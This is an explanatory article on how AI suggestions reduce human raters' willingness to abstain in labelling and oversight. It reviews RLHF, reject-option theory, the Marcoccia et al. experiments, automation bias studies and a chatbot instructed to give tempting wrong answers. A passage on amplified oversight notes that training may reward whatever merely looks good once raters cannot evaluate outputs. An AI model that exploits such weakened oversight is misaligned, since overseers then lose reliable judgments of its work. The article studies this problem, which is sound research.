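# AI assistance and the loss of human abstention in oversight and labeling

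## What does it mean for a human judge to abstain, and why does it matter?

Abstention is a human judge's choice to give no verdict, whether by skipping an item, answering "I don't know" or passing the item to someone else. People who label data or score the output of AI systems regularly face that choice, and their decisions affect how those systems are trained and tested. Some of them now see an AI's suggested answer before they have settled on their own.

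A rater who has to judge whether one sentence in a chatbot's reply is true may search the web for a couple of minutes, find one page that partly supports the sentence and another that does not address it, and still be unable to tell. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 475 online workers, using replies from Google's Gemini. Raters could choose among five verdicts, including "Accurate", "Inaccurate" and "Disputed". They could also choose "Can't confidently assess" or press a Skip button, though the researchers asked them to try to avoid both. The researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect answer. This is defensible, since every sentence had a reference label and the study measured how often raters reached it, but it means that raters who can't tell score better on average by guessing between true and false than by saying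 they don't know.

### The forms abstention takes

Raters have several ways of not answering, and whoever runs the process learns something different from each:

- A skip leaves no verdict and usually no reason. The sentence may have been garbled, or tedious, or beyond what the rater could check.
- "Can't assess" means that the rater tried and the evidence within reach did not settle the matter. It marks the item as hard or the instructions as unclear.
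- A tie is strictly a verdict: these two outputs are equally good. A rater who cannot tell which is better may press the same button, though, and then nobody can separate "they are the same" from "I don't know".
- "Inconclusive" is a formal finding in some professions, forensic examination among them. The examiner did the work, and the material did not support a conclusion either way.
- Escalation produces a verdict later, from someone more expert and more expensive. The pattern of escalations also shows where the first group's competence ends.
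- A very low confidence score, attached to a verdict, comes close to abstention, but only if somebody reads the score. Jain and colleagues collected confidence on a four-point scale and did not use it in their analysis, so an "Accurate" from a rater who was "not at all confident" weighed as much as one from a rater who was sure.

### Where the verdicts go

Much of the rating work on AI outputs feeds a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. The researchers used many such comparisons to fit a separate model, called the reward model, which assigns a score to any behaviour. They then trained the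 original system to get high scores. The person's judgment therefore affects the final system only through the reward model.

For language models the items are two replies, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split between raters, and a lead of two points predicts that about 88% will prefer the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

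Christiano and colleagues gave raters two ways to avoid choosing between a pair of clips. A rater could mark the clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, so the reward model learned to score them alike. Or the rater could say that the clips were impossible to compare, and the researchers excluded the pair from the data, leaving no trace of the judgment in it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that practical methods still do not model the two cases separately and instead discard the pairs that people could not compare.

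Many interfaces leave judges little room to abstain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes early work on language models that used an eight-point preference scale. The scale had no midpoint, so labellers could not record a tie, and the developers reduced each answer to a binary signal before training. In the robotics study *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the instructions told five volunteers to try to avoid "equal" answers. The screen displayed a machine-generated score for each clip to help when they did not know which was better, which is when they might otherwise have abstained. Even so, in comparisons of this kind most labellers preferred the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy.

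Human oversight assumes that people can judge what they see. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check alone. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while in another method an AI critic points out flaws in the output under review. Jain and colleagues, who prefer the term "amplified oversight", warn that when raters can no longer evaluate an output reliably, training may reward whatever looks good. An honest "can't assess" from a rater is one of the few signs of this problem.

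AI suggestions can enter at each of these stages. In ordinary labelling, a model may fill in a label for a person to accept or correct, which is called pre-annotation. In comparisons for a reward model, the rater may see an AI's critique or proposed rating next to the outputs. Scalable oversight relies on AI assistance by design.

Oversight schemes may also decide which items people see. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's rating wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62 and used human ratings for the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. "Can't assess" is probably the honest answer more often for these sentences than for the others, and the AI's proposed verdicts are also least reliable on them.

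### When an answer is worth giving

Whether to answer or abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on what hangs on it. Suppose a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses l, and abstaining is worth zero. A judge who is right with probability p can expect pg − (1 − p)l from answering. That exceeds zero only if

p > l / (g + l)

The answering threshold is the confidence a rater needs for answering to be better than abstaining. If a correct fact-check earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, the threshold is 3/4, so a rater who is 70% sure should abstain.

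Abstaining may itself be worth something, because an expert then takes the item. Call that value a. The judge should now answer only if

p > (a + l) / (g + l)

Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and each referral carries a penalty of 0.2. Passing the sentence on is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the confidence threshold for answering rises to 3.6/4, or 90%. The rater who was 80% sure should now escalate, though they should have answered when no expert was available.

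The value a can also be negative. *Learning with Rejection* mentions the price of additional medical tests, or of routing a caller to a customer representative. A supervisor's disapproval of skipping has the same effect. Any such penalty lowers the threshold. If abstaining is penalized as much as an error, a equals −l and the threshold is zero, so the judge should always guess. The fact-checking study scored answers this way, although the raters' ordinary hourly pay did not depend on the score.

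Whether a judge should abstain also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are only two verdicts, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining is never better than answering when a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. On an open question, the judge's best answer may have only a 10% chance of being right, and with the same stakes abstaining is better.

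The rule comes from the study of machine classifiers. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an item instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simple two-class version. It assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and c to a rejection, so the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. (This is the formula above with g = 0, l = 1 and a = −c.) The same paper points out that the system only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not whether it is 88% or 96%. This is encouraging for human judges, who can seldom put a precise figure on their doubts.

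However, the probability estimates must fall on the correct side of the rejection threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule guarantees the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the probabilities are exactly right. A classifier that overestimates its chances of being correct accepts items it should have rejected, and one that underestimates them rejects items it could have handled.

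### Being sure, and being sure enough

People make the same two kinds of mistake, and psychologists have a way to separate the causes. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divided the decision to answer into steps. A person first comes up with a best candidate answer, then estimates how likely it is to be right (monitoring). The person then compares that estimate with a threshold to decide whether to answer or hold back (control).

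To test this, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa sixty general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then went through the questions again and could leave any blank. Some gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, which made the ideal confidence threshold for answering 0.50. The others gained one and lost ten, which made it 10/11, or about 0.91. The thresholds that best fitted the students' behaviour averaged 0.61 and 0.84, so the heavier penalty made students more cautious, but by less than the payoffs warranted. A simple threshold on confidence accounted for 92% of their decisions to answer or withhold.

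A second experiment, with thirty students, impaired monitoring but not control. It mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. On ordinary questions, the students' average confidence was 31% and their accuracy was 28%. On deceptive questions, their confidence was 32% but their accuracy was only 12%. Yet their estimated confidence thresholds for answering were similar, at 0.68 for ordinary questions and 0.63 for deceptive ones. The students applied a normal standard to misleading confidence, and they could not tell from their own experience of the question that it was misleading.

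An AI suggestion could affect monitoring by raising the rater's estimate that the answer on the screen is correct. That increase is justified if the AI is usually right about such items. If the suggestion is merely fluent, the rater may be confident without good reason, like the student who is sure about Sydney. The suggestion could instead affect control, leaving the rater just as doubtful but more willing to answer, perhaps because the tool now shares the blame for a mistake. It also gives a possible answer to raters who had none.

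The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because better information about the AI's reliability would help with a monitoring problem but do little about a lowered threshold for answering. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that measured abstention directly but did not identify the mechanism. The paper's possible explanations include trust in the AI, a sense that committing to an answer has less of a downside, and fluency that cuts off the feeling of doubt. Telling these apart would take confidence ratings for the answers people withhold as well as those they give, which the two-pass procedure in Haifa provided.

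### Coverage and selective accuracy

Two numbers describe the result of any abstention policy. Coverage is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are correct. In the multiple-choice half of Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, which had five options per question, one rose as the other fell. The coverage figures are calculated from the average numbers of answers given and withheld.

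| Condition | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| May abstain; gain 1, lose 1 | about 55% | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| May abstain; gain 1, lose 10 | about 48% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

An organisation can set this trade-off by assigning a penalty to each abstention, by capping the error rate and maximising coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimising errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the items by expected loss and abstain on those above a cut-off.

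The last column of the table shows that abstention can go too far. More than a third of the answers that students withheld under the milder payoffs would have been right, some of them by luck. In earlier work by the same two psychologists, the freedom to abstain raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and reduced right answers by only 3 points, while a harsher penalty raised accuracy by another 15 points but reduced right answers by 13. A rater who answers only the ten easiest questions in a hundred may have perfect selective accuracy and be of almost no use. Fumera and colleagues point out that somebody has to deal with the rejected items, often by hand, and that this usually takes too much time when the rejection rate is high.

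So a fall in abstention when AI suggestions appear is not in itself a loss. Suppose suggestions raise coverage from 55 items in a hundred to 95. If selective accuracy stays at 84%, the number of right answers rises from 46 to 80, and the fall in abstention is not a loss. If selective accuracy drops to 50%, the number of right answers stays about the same, but there are more than five times as many wrong ones.

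## Do people stop saying "I don't know" when an AI answer is available?

People almost stop saying "I don't know" when an AI answer is available, according to the experiments that have measured this directly. In a paper published in July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people hard questions, which they could always decline to answer. People declined 17% to 44% of the time without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% of the time when an AI's answer was available. The AI's answers were nearly always wrong, and people with access to them got far fewer questions right than people without.

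### Six questions about films

Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose questions that people find hard and that their language model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, tends to answer with invented details. Using an unreliable AI let them separate the use of AI from its accuracy. If the AI had been reliable, a fall in abstention might only have meant that people were making sensible use of a good tool.

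Participants answered in their own words, and two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as an abstention, and a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. They agreed on almost all the answers. They had also planned to check their coding with two language models, but both models were unreliable at the task.

The five experiments differed mainly in how participants received the AI's answer. The table gives the average share of a participant's six responses that were abstentions. For Studies 2 to 4, the percentages cover only the groups with no money at stake, but the participant counts include everyone.

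| Study | Participants | How people got the AI's answer | Abstention without AI | Abstention with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, generated live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, from stored answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, from stored answers; confidence rating after every question | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, from stored answers | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown unasked, from stored answers | 35% | 1% |

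The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance (preregistration) for four of the five studies, all except Study 1b, a near-copy of Study 1a. Live queries can fail or lag when the model is busy, so from Study 1b onwards the researchers showed an answer picked at random from three that the model had given to the same question in Study 1a. Failed queries may partly explain why abstention fell less in Study 1a.

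Study 4 is the closest to ordinary labelling work, where a pre-annotation appears whether or not the rater wants one. Abstention fell about as much as in Study 3, where people had to ask for the AI's answer. This is less surprising given that participants in Study 2 with no money at stake asked for it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions.

### Where the wrong answers came from

The new answers were mostly wrong, and people with AI also lost answers that they would have got right. These are the results for Study 3 without stakes, as shares of all responses:

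| Response | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 31.7% | 1.7% | −30.0 points |
| Right | 27.8% | 10.5% | −17.3 points |
| Wrong | 40.5% | 87.8% | +47.3 points |

Coverage rose from 68% to 98%, while selective accuracy fell from about 41% to 11%. Wrong answers rose by 47 points, with a net 30 points coming from lost abstentions and 17 from lost right answers. If the suggestions had only persuaded doubtful people to answer, they would have caused a little under two thirds of that increase.

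"On net" matters because the two groups contained different people, so nobody can tell what one person's "I don't know" would have become with AI. Some people who would have abstained may have ended up with a right answer while a larger number moved from right to wrong, and the totals would look the same.

The pattern held in Study 4, where wrong answers rose by 53 points, 33 of them replacing abstentions and 20 replacing right answers. In Study 2, where people abstained less to begin with, wrong answers rose by about 34 points, slightly more than half of them replacing right answers.

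People probably thought very little for themselves once they had an AI suggestion. The suggestions came from eighteen stored answers, three for each question. Only one matched the researchers' list of acceptable answers (a green turtle), and one more contained an acceptable answer ("white", for a kit described as white with dark blue trim). A person who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. Participants with AI and no stakes scored 10.0% in Study 2, 10.5% in Study 3 and 7.2% in Study 4. These averages are consistent with copying but can't prove it.

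Some of the right answers people lost when the AI was available were lucky guesses, because the marking was generous. "A car" counted as right for the question about Monica's vehicle, "a cat" for the one about Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle's colour. Someone who had never seen these films could pick up several points by naming the most obvious animal or colour. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out, and some surely did. Losing lucky guesses also lowers accuracy, but it is less alarming than losing knowledge.

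### Confidence

Only Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence, from 0 to 100, after every question. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI got 27.6% of the questions right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with AI got only 10.0% right, which made them about 66 points too confident.

The extra abstentions in the group without AI explain little of this gap. Even if everyone who abstained gave a confidence of zero, average confidence in the answers people gave would be about 36 without AI and 77 with it.

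These confidence ratings bear on whether AI changes how likely people think they are to be right (monitoring) or how sure they need to be before answering (control). Marcoccia and colleagues lean towards control, with a fluent answer lowering the threshold. Their confidence figures fit monitoring at least as well, because a person who feels 76% sure would answer under most ordinary thresholds, even if the threshold had not moved. The threshold was also already low, since people without AI answered 83% of the questions in Study 2 while feeling about 30% sure, presumably because there was no penalty for a wrong guess. However, people rated their confidence after answering, and they may feel surer of an answer once they have committed to it.

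### What money changed

In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. The sums are small, but a participant could gain or lose up to 60 cents in a task with a base fee of 30 pence.

| Study | Stakes | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
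| 2 | 10 cents | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | None | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 | None | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The main preregistered prediction was that people would abstain more when errors cost them money, but that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for example, these stakes raised abstention by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

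This does not establish that people with AI respond to stakes just as strongly. In Study 3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points less response with AI to about 5 points more, so AI could have weakened the effect considerably without the experiment detecting it. The answer also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. In relative terms, stakes had a much larger effect with AI in Study 3, where abstention more than quadrupled from a tiny base, compared with a rise of about a quarter without AI.

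A secondary prediction was that stakes would raise abstention among people working alone. This held only in Study 3, as the increases in Studies 2 and 4 were too small to distinguish from chance. Study 3 added an on-screen reminder of the payment rule to every question, which might explain why stakes worked better there than in Study 2, but Study 4 used the same reminder.

Stakes did make people with AI more accurate in all three studies. One sentence in the paper's results for Study 4 wrongly states that money improved accuracy when AI advice was unavailable. The figures beside it show that accuracy without AI was 27.1% in both groups, while accuracy with AI roughly doubled, from 7.2% to 14.3%. Since Study 4 displayed the AI's suggestion on every question, this gain must have come from people rejecting suggestions they saw. Wrong answers fell by 13 points, with about 7 points becoming right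 answers and 6 becoming abstentions.

So people with money at stake could resist the suggestions to some extent, but they still abstained far less than people working alone for no reward. Their selective accuracy in Study 4 was only about 15%.

### The figures in the press

News reports gave several of these numbers without identifying the studies they came from. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* described a single result in which "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The abstention figures are from Study 1b, the accuracy figures are averages for the groups without stakes in Studies 2, 3 and 4, and the confidence figures are from Study 2 alone. No group showed all three changes. In Study 2, the only one to measure all three, abstention fell from 17% to 1%.

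The Next Web also reported that money raised the willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%. The 8% matches Study 3, but the figure without stakes in that study was 2%, not 3%. In Study 2, money made almost no difference to how often people with AI abstained.

The headline's "twice as confident" is based on the paper's abstract, which reports that confidence nearly doubled. That describes the groups with stakes, where confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5. Without stakes, confidence rose to more than two and a half times its original level.

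TechRadar's *'For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important'* made a different mistake, reporting that only 3% of participants with AI were willing to say "I don't know", when the 3% is a share of responses. Each participant gave six responses, so someone who abstained once and answered five times contributed to the figure without always refusing to admit ignorance or always admitting it.

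### How far the result extends

The fall in abstention appeared in five separate groups of people and was 41 points in Study 1b, which is too large and consistent to be a sampling fluke. It is less certain what the abstentions represented and whether the same thing would happen in other settings.

People without AI or stakes abstained on 17% of questions in Study 2 and 32% in Study 3, although the questions were identical. For these groups, the only planned difference was that Study 2 asked for a confidence rating after each question. A rating scale gives people another way to express doubt, because they can guess "a dog" and mark themselves 5% sure. If this explains the difference, some of the doubt that people express by abstaining in one interface is recorded as low confidence in another, and the size of the AI effect depends on what else is on the screen. However, the two studies recruited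 different people at different times, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

People got almost exactly the same share of questions right in both groups, 27.6% and 27.8%. The extra answers in Study 2 therefore seem to have added nothing but errors, and people in Study 3 gave up little by abstaining. (With stakes the comparison is less flattering to abstention, since about a third of the extra answers in Study 2 were right.)

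Some of the blanks may reflect low effort instead of doubt. A participant hurrying through a 30-pence survey can leave the box empty or press a few random keys, and the researchers counted both as abstentions. If that person sees an AI answer, they can copy it about as easily. Abstention would then fall without any change in how people handle uncertainty. There is some evidence against this explanation, because people abstained more when they were paid for right answers. But a blank was also the safe choice under those payment rules, so a lazy participant had little reason to try harder. Counting the explicit "I don't know" answers separately from the blanks would help, and others could try this because the researchers have published their data.

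The researchers also did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. Some participants without AI may have used a search engine or their own chatbot. When stakes improved accuracy, people may have trusted their own judgment more, or they may have checked the AI's suggestion online. The difference matters to an organisation that employs raters, because raters can check a suggestion only if they have time and a source.

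The experiments had many participants but only six questions, all of one kind. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the subject should not matter, since any fluent answer could have the same effect, and the result held for both famous and obscure films. That is plausible for trivia, but a rater comparing two essays or checking a proof has the material in front of them and can find reasons to disagree with the AI, which is hard to do with a half-remembered film. None of the experiments compared AI suggestions with those from a stranger or a search engine, so the effect may have less to do with AI than with having any answer on the screen.

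An older experiment found a small effect in the opposite direction. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* describes how psychologist Evan Risko's team asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, with internet access for half of the study. Participants said whether they knew each answer, and when they had access, they had to look up any answer they didn't know. With access, they were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know. The information was just as easy to get as in the film experiments, but people got it only after saying they didn't know the answer. When an AI suggestion appears before people give their verdict, they no longer have that reason to say "I don't know".

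The experiment differs most from normal rating work in the quality of its AI, which was right at most one time in nine. That is much worse than the aids raters normally see. Even on the difficult sentences that Jain and colleagues passed to human fact-checkers, the AI's own verdict was right 60.5% of the time. Whether participants were unreasonable to trust the film answers depends on what they had reason to expect from an AI, and their experience outside the experiment may have led them to expect much better.

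The paper's supplement illustrates how quickly this condition can change. On July 9, 2026, the researchers put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they present the replies as evidence that leading models also hallucinate. But by the paper's list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six right, missing only Monica's vehicle, and Claude got at least three. If participants had copied ChatGPT's replies as readily as they seem to have copied the stored ones, abstention would still have almost vanished, but more than 80% of their answers would have been right.

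Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually correct, and nobody seems to have tested this. As of early December 2026, no outside replication or detailed critique of their method appears to have come out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026) is about how people's acceptance of advice changes when they know the AI will sometimes decline to give any, not how often people themselves decline to answer.

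## What does research on automation bias lead us to expect?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow or wait for an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Research suggests that people with such an aid often follow it even when it is wrong. Psychologists began to study this bias in the 1990s, mainly in simulated cockpits, with aids that were right far more often than the AI in the film experiments. Their results are therefore relevant to the case those experiments left out, in which the suggestion is usually correct. However, the psychologists seldom gave people a way to decline to judge, so any prediction about abstention is an inference.

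### Omission and commission errors

People make two kinds of error with an imperfect aid. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the aid, without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka described it in more detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were a hundred such events.

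Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

| Outcome | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | No instructions to follow |
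| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

As the last row shows, students with the aid did better over the whole task than students without it. Skitka and colleagues write in the published abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that result holds for the events on which the aid failed. Students who obeyed the aid every time would have got 88 events right, and the students with the aid scored almost exactly that.

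Their behaviour was an error because they had a better source of information, an infallible gauge on the same screen that they could check at a glance. The participants in the film experiments had no such source, and a rater has none either when the only check is a web search that may turn up nothing.

Excessive trust in the aid does not explain the errors very well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it relied on it even though they thought, on average, that it had announced only 81%. Those who agreed that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered that question after the task, so they may have been explaining their own mistakes.

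Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system gave a false engine fire message. The pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, but said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

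In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who described how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so some may not have realised how little they had checked. This matters for abstention because someone who believes they saw confirming evidence has no doubt to report.

### Did they see the evidence?

People who make commission errors may overlook the conflicting evidence, or they may see it and trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one, the computer indicated that the first engine of an aircraft was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. Each time, Skitka told them how often each source was right, for example 80% of the time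 for the computer and 90% for the gauges.

The automation bias disappeared in the three written scenarios, where the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). In the aircraft scenario, most students chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had probably failed to look at the gauges. This seems right, although the written scenarios also removed the joystick and the time pressure. Unlike these students, raters are seldom told how reliable an AI suggestion is.

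The other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, showed a different bias. One source recommended acting and the other recommended carrying on as normal, and students leaned towards whichever recommended action. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some commission errors in the flight task may therefore reflect a preference for acting, since the wrong instructions there also called for action. If raters experience giving a verdict as acting and skipping as not acting, the same preference would make them less likely to abstain, and a suggestion gives them something to act on.

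Workload probably matters too. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency about automation occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. That condition fits a pilot in a cockpit better than a rater with one item on the screen.

### Ability and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate two reasons for bad answers. Suppose a radiologist has to say whether each mammogram shows cancer. Every image provides some strength of evidence, which is higher on average when there is cancer, and the radiologist says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Let H be the share of cancers that get a "yes" (hits) and F the share of healthy images that do (false alarms). Then:

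d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The quantity d′ measures how well the radiologist tells the two kinds of image apart, and c measures reluctance to say "yes". A radiologist with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If the radiologist becomes more reluctant to say "yes", the rates might fall to 50% and 2%, which leaves d′ at about 2 and raises c to about 1. If the radiologist instead looks less carefully, the rates might become 69% and 31%, which halves d′ and leaves c at 0.

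*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. When it missed the cancer, radiologists using it found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% for unassisted radiologists. Those using AI also fixated on the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Taib and colleagues infer that these radiologists searched less and so overlooked lesions.

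Simple obedience to the AI doesn't explain the results for false alarms. Radiologists with AI correctly cleared 39% of the cases it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without it. So they said "yes" less often in both sets of images. Treating the two sets as one test gives a rough estimate that c rose from about −0.7 to 0, while d′ fell from about −0.25 to −0.56. (The values of d′ are negative because the images that misled the AI also mislead people.) By this estimate, the larger change was a greater reluctance to say "yes", perhaps because radiologists expected the AI to catch what they missed. The small drop in fixations seems unlikely to explain a 32-point drop in detection on its own.

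### What changes when people can abstain

A judge who may abstain has two cut-offs for the evidence instead of one. The judge says "true" when the evidence is above the upper cut-off, "false" when it is below the lower one, and "I don't know" when it is in between. The judge can abstain less often because the cut-offs move closer together (a change in control), or because the evidence, as the judge experiences it, moves out of the range between them (a change in monitoring).

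Suppose half the statements in a set are true. The evidence averages +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The rater abstains when the evidence falls between −0.5 and +0.5, and so answers only when at least about 62% confident. The table shows what might happen when an AI suggestion appears.

| Situation | Abstention | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
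| No suggestion | 34% | 76% |
| The cut-offs narrow to −0.1 and +0.1 | 7% | 71% |
| The suggestion shifts the evidence by 2 towards its answer, and is right half the time | 8% | 54% |
| The suggestion shifts the evidence by 2 towards its answer, and is right 90% of the time | 3% | 91% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same abstention rate. In the second, the rater can still tell true from false as well as before, while in the third a worthless suggestion has almost eliminated that ability. In the last row the suggestion influences the rater exactly as strongly, but the fall in abstention is an improvement.

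A rater who knowingly skipped the web search ought to say "I don't know" more often, so looking less carefully would not by itself reduce abstention. Abstention falls only if the rater accepts the AI's suggestion in place of the missing evidence, or stops caring that the evidence is missing.

Experiments that force a choice cannot distinguish these cases. They can estimate d′ and the position of a single cut-off, but not the width of the middle zone, because people have to choose an answer even when a case falls inside it. The flight task has a related problem, since its scoring counted students who pressed nothing as missing the event, whether they had overlooked the gauge or had seen it and hesitated.

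### Accountability

People who check an automated aid too little might check more if they were answerable for their accuracy. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, an early series of studies, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But pilots whom the researchers had made accountable did no better than the rest. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that someone will review the flight would achieve little.

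Other attempts to impose accountability had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) summarises a hiring experiment with 93 people, in which it helped to inform participants about the tool's error rates and biases, but not to stress that they were responsible for the final decision.

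Skitka also found that teaching people about specific kinds of error worked better than telling them to check the aid. In a second flight experiment, with 144 students, those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with the usual training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and giving the pilot a human partner made no clear difference. None of these measures, including the training about errors, reduced omission errors.

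Accountability could push abstention either way, because raters may have to answer for their skips as well as their mistakes.

### Chatbots and doctors

The concern now extends well beyond cockpits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Some of the best recent evidence on how people use a chatbot's answers comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

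Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o through a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. In the first study, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of answers right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not.

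These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

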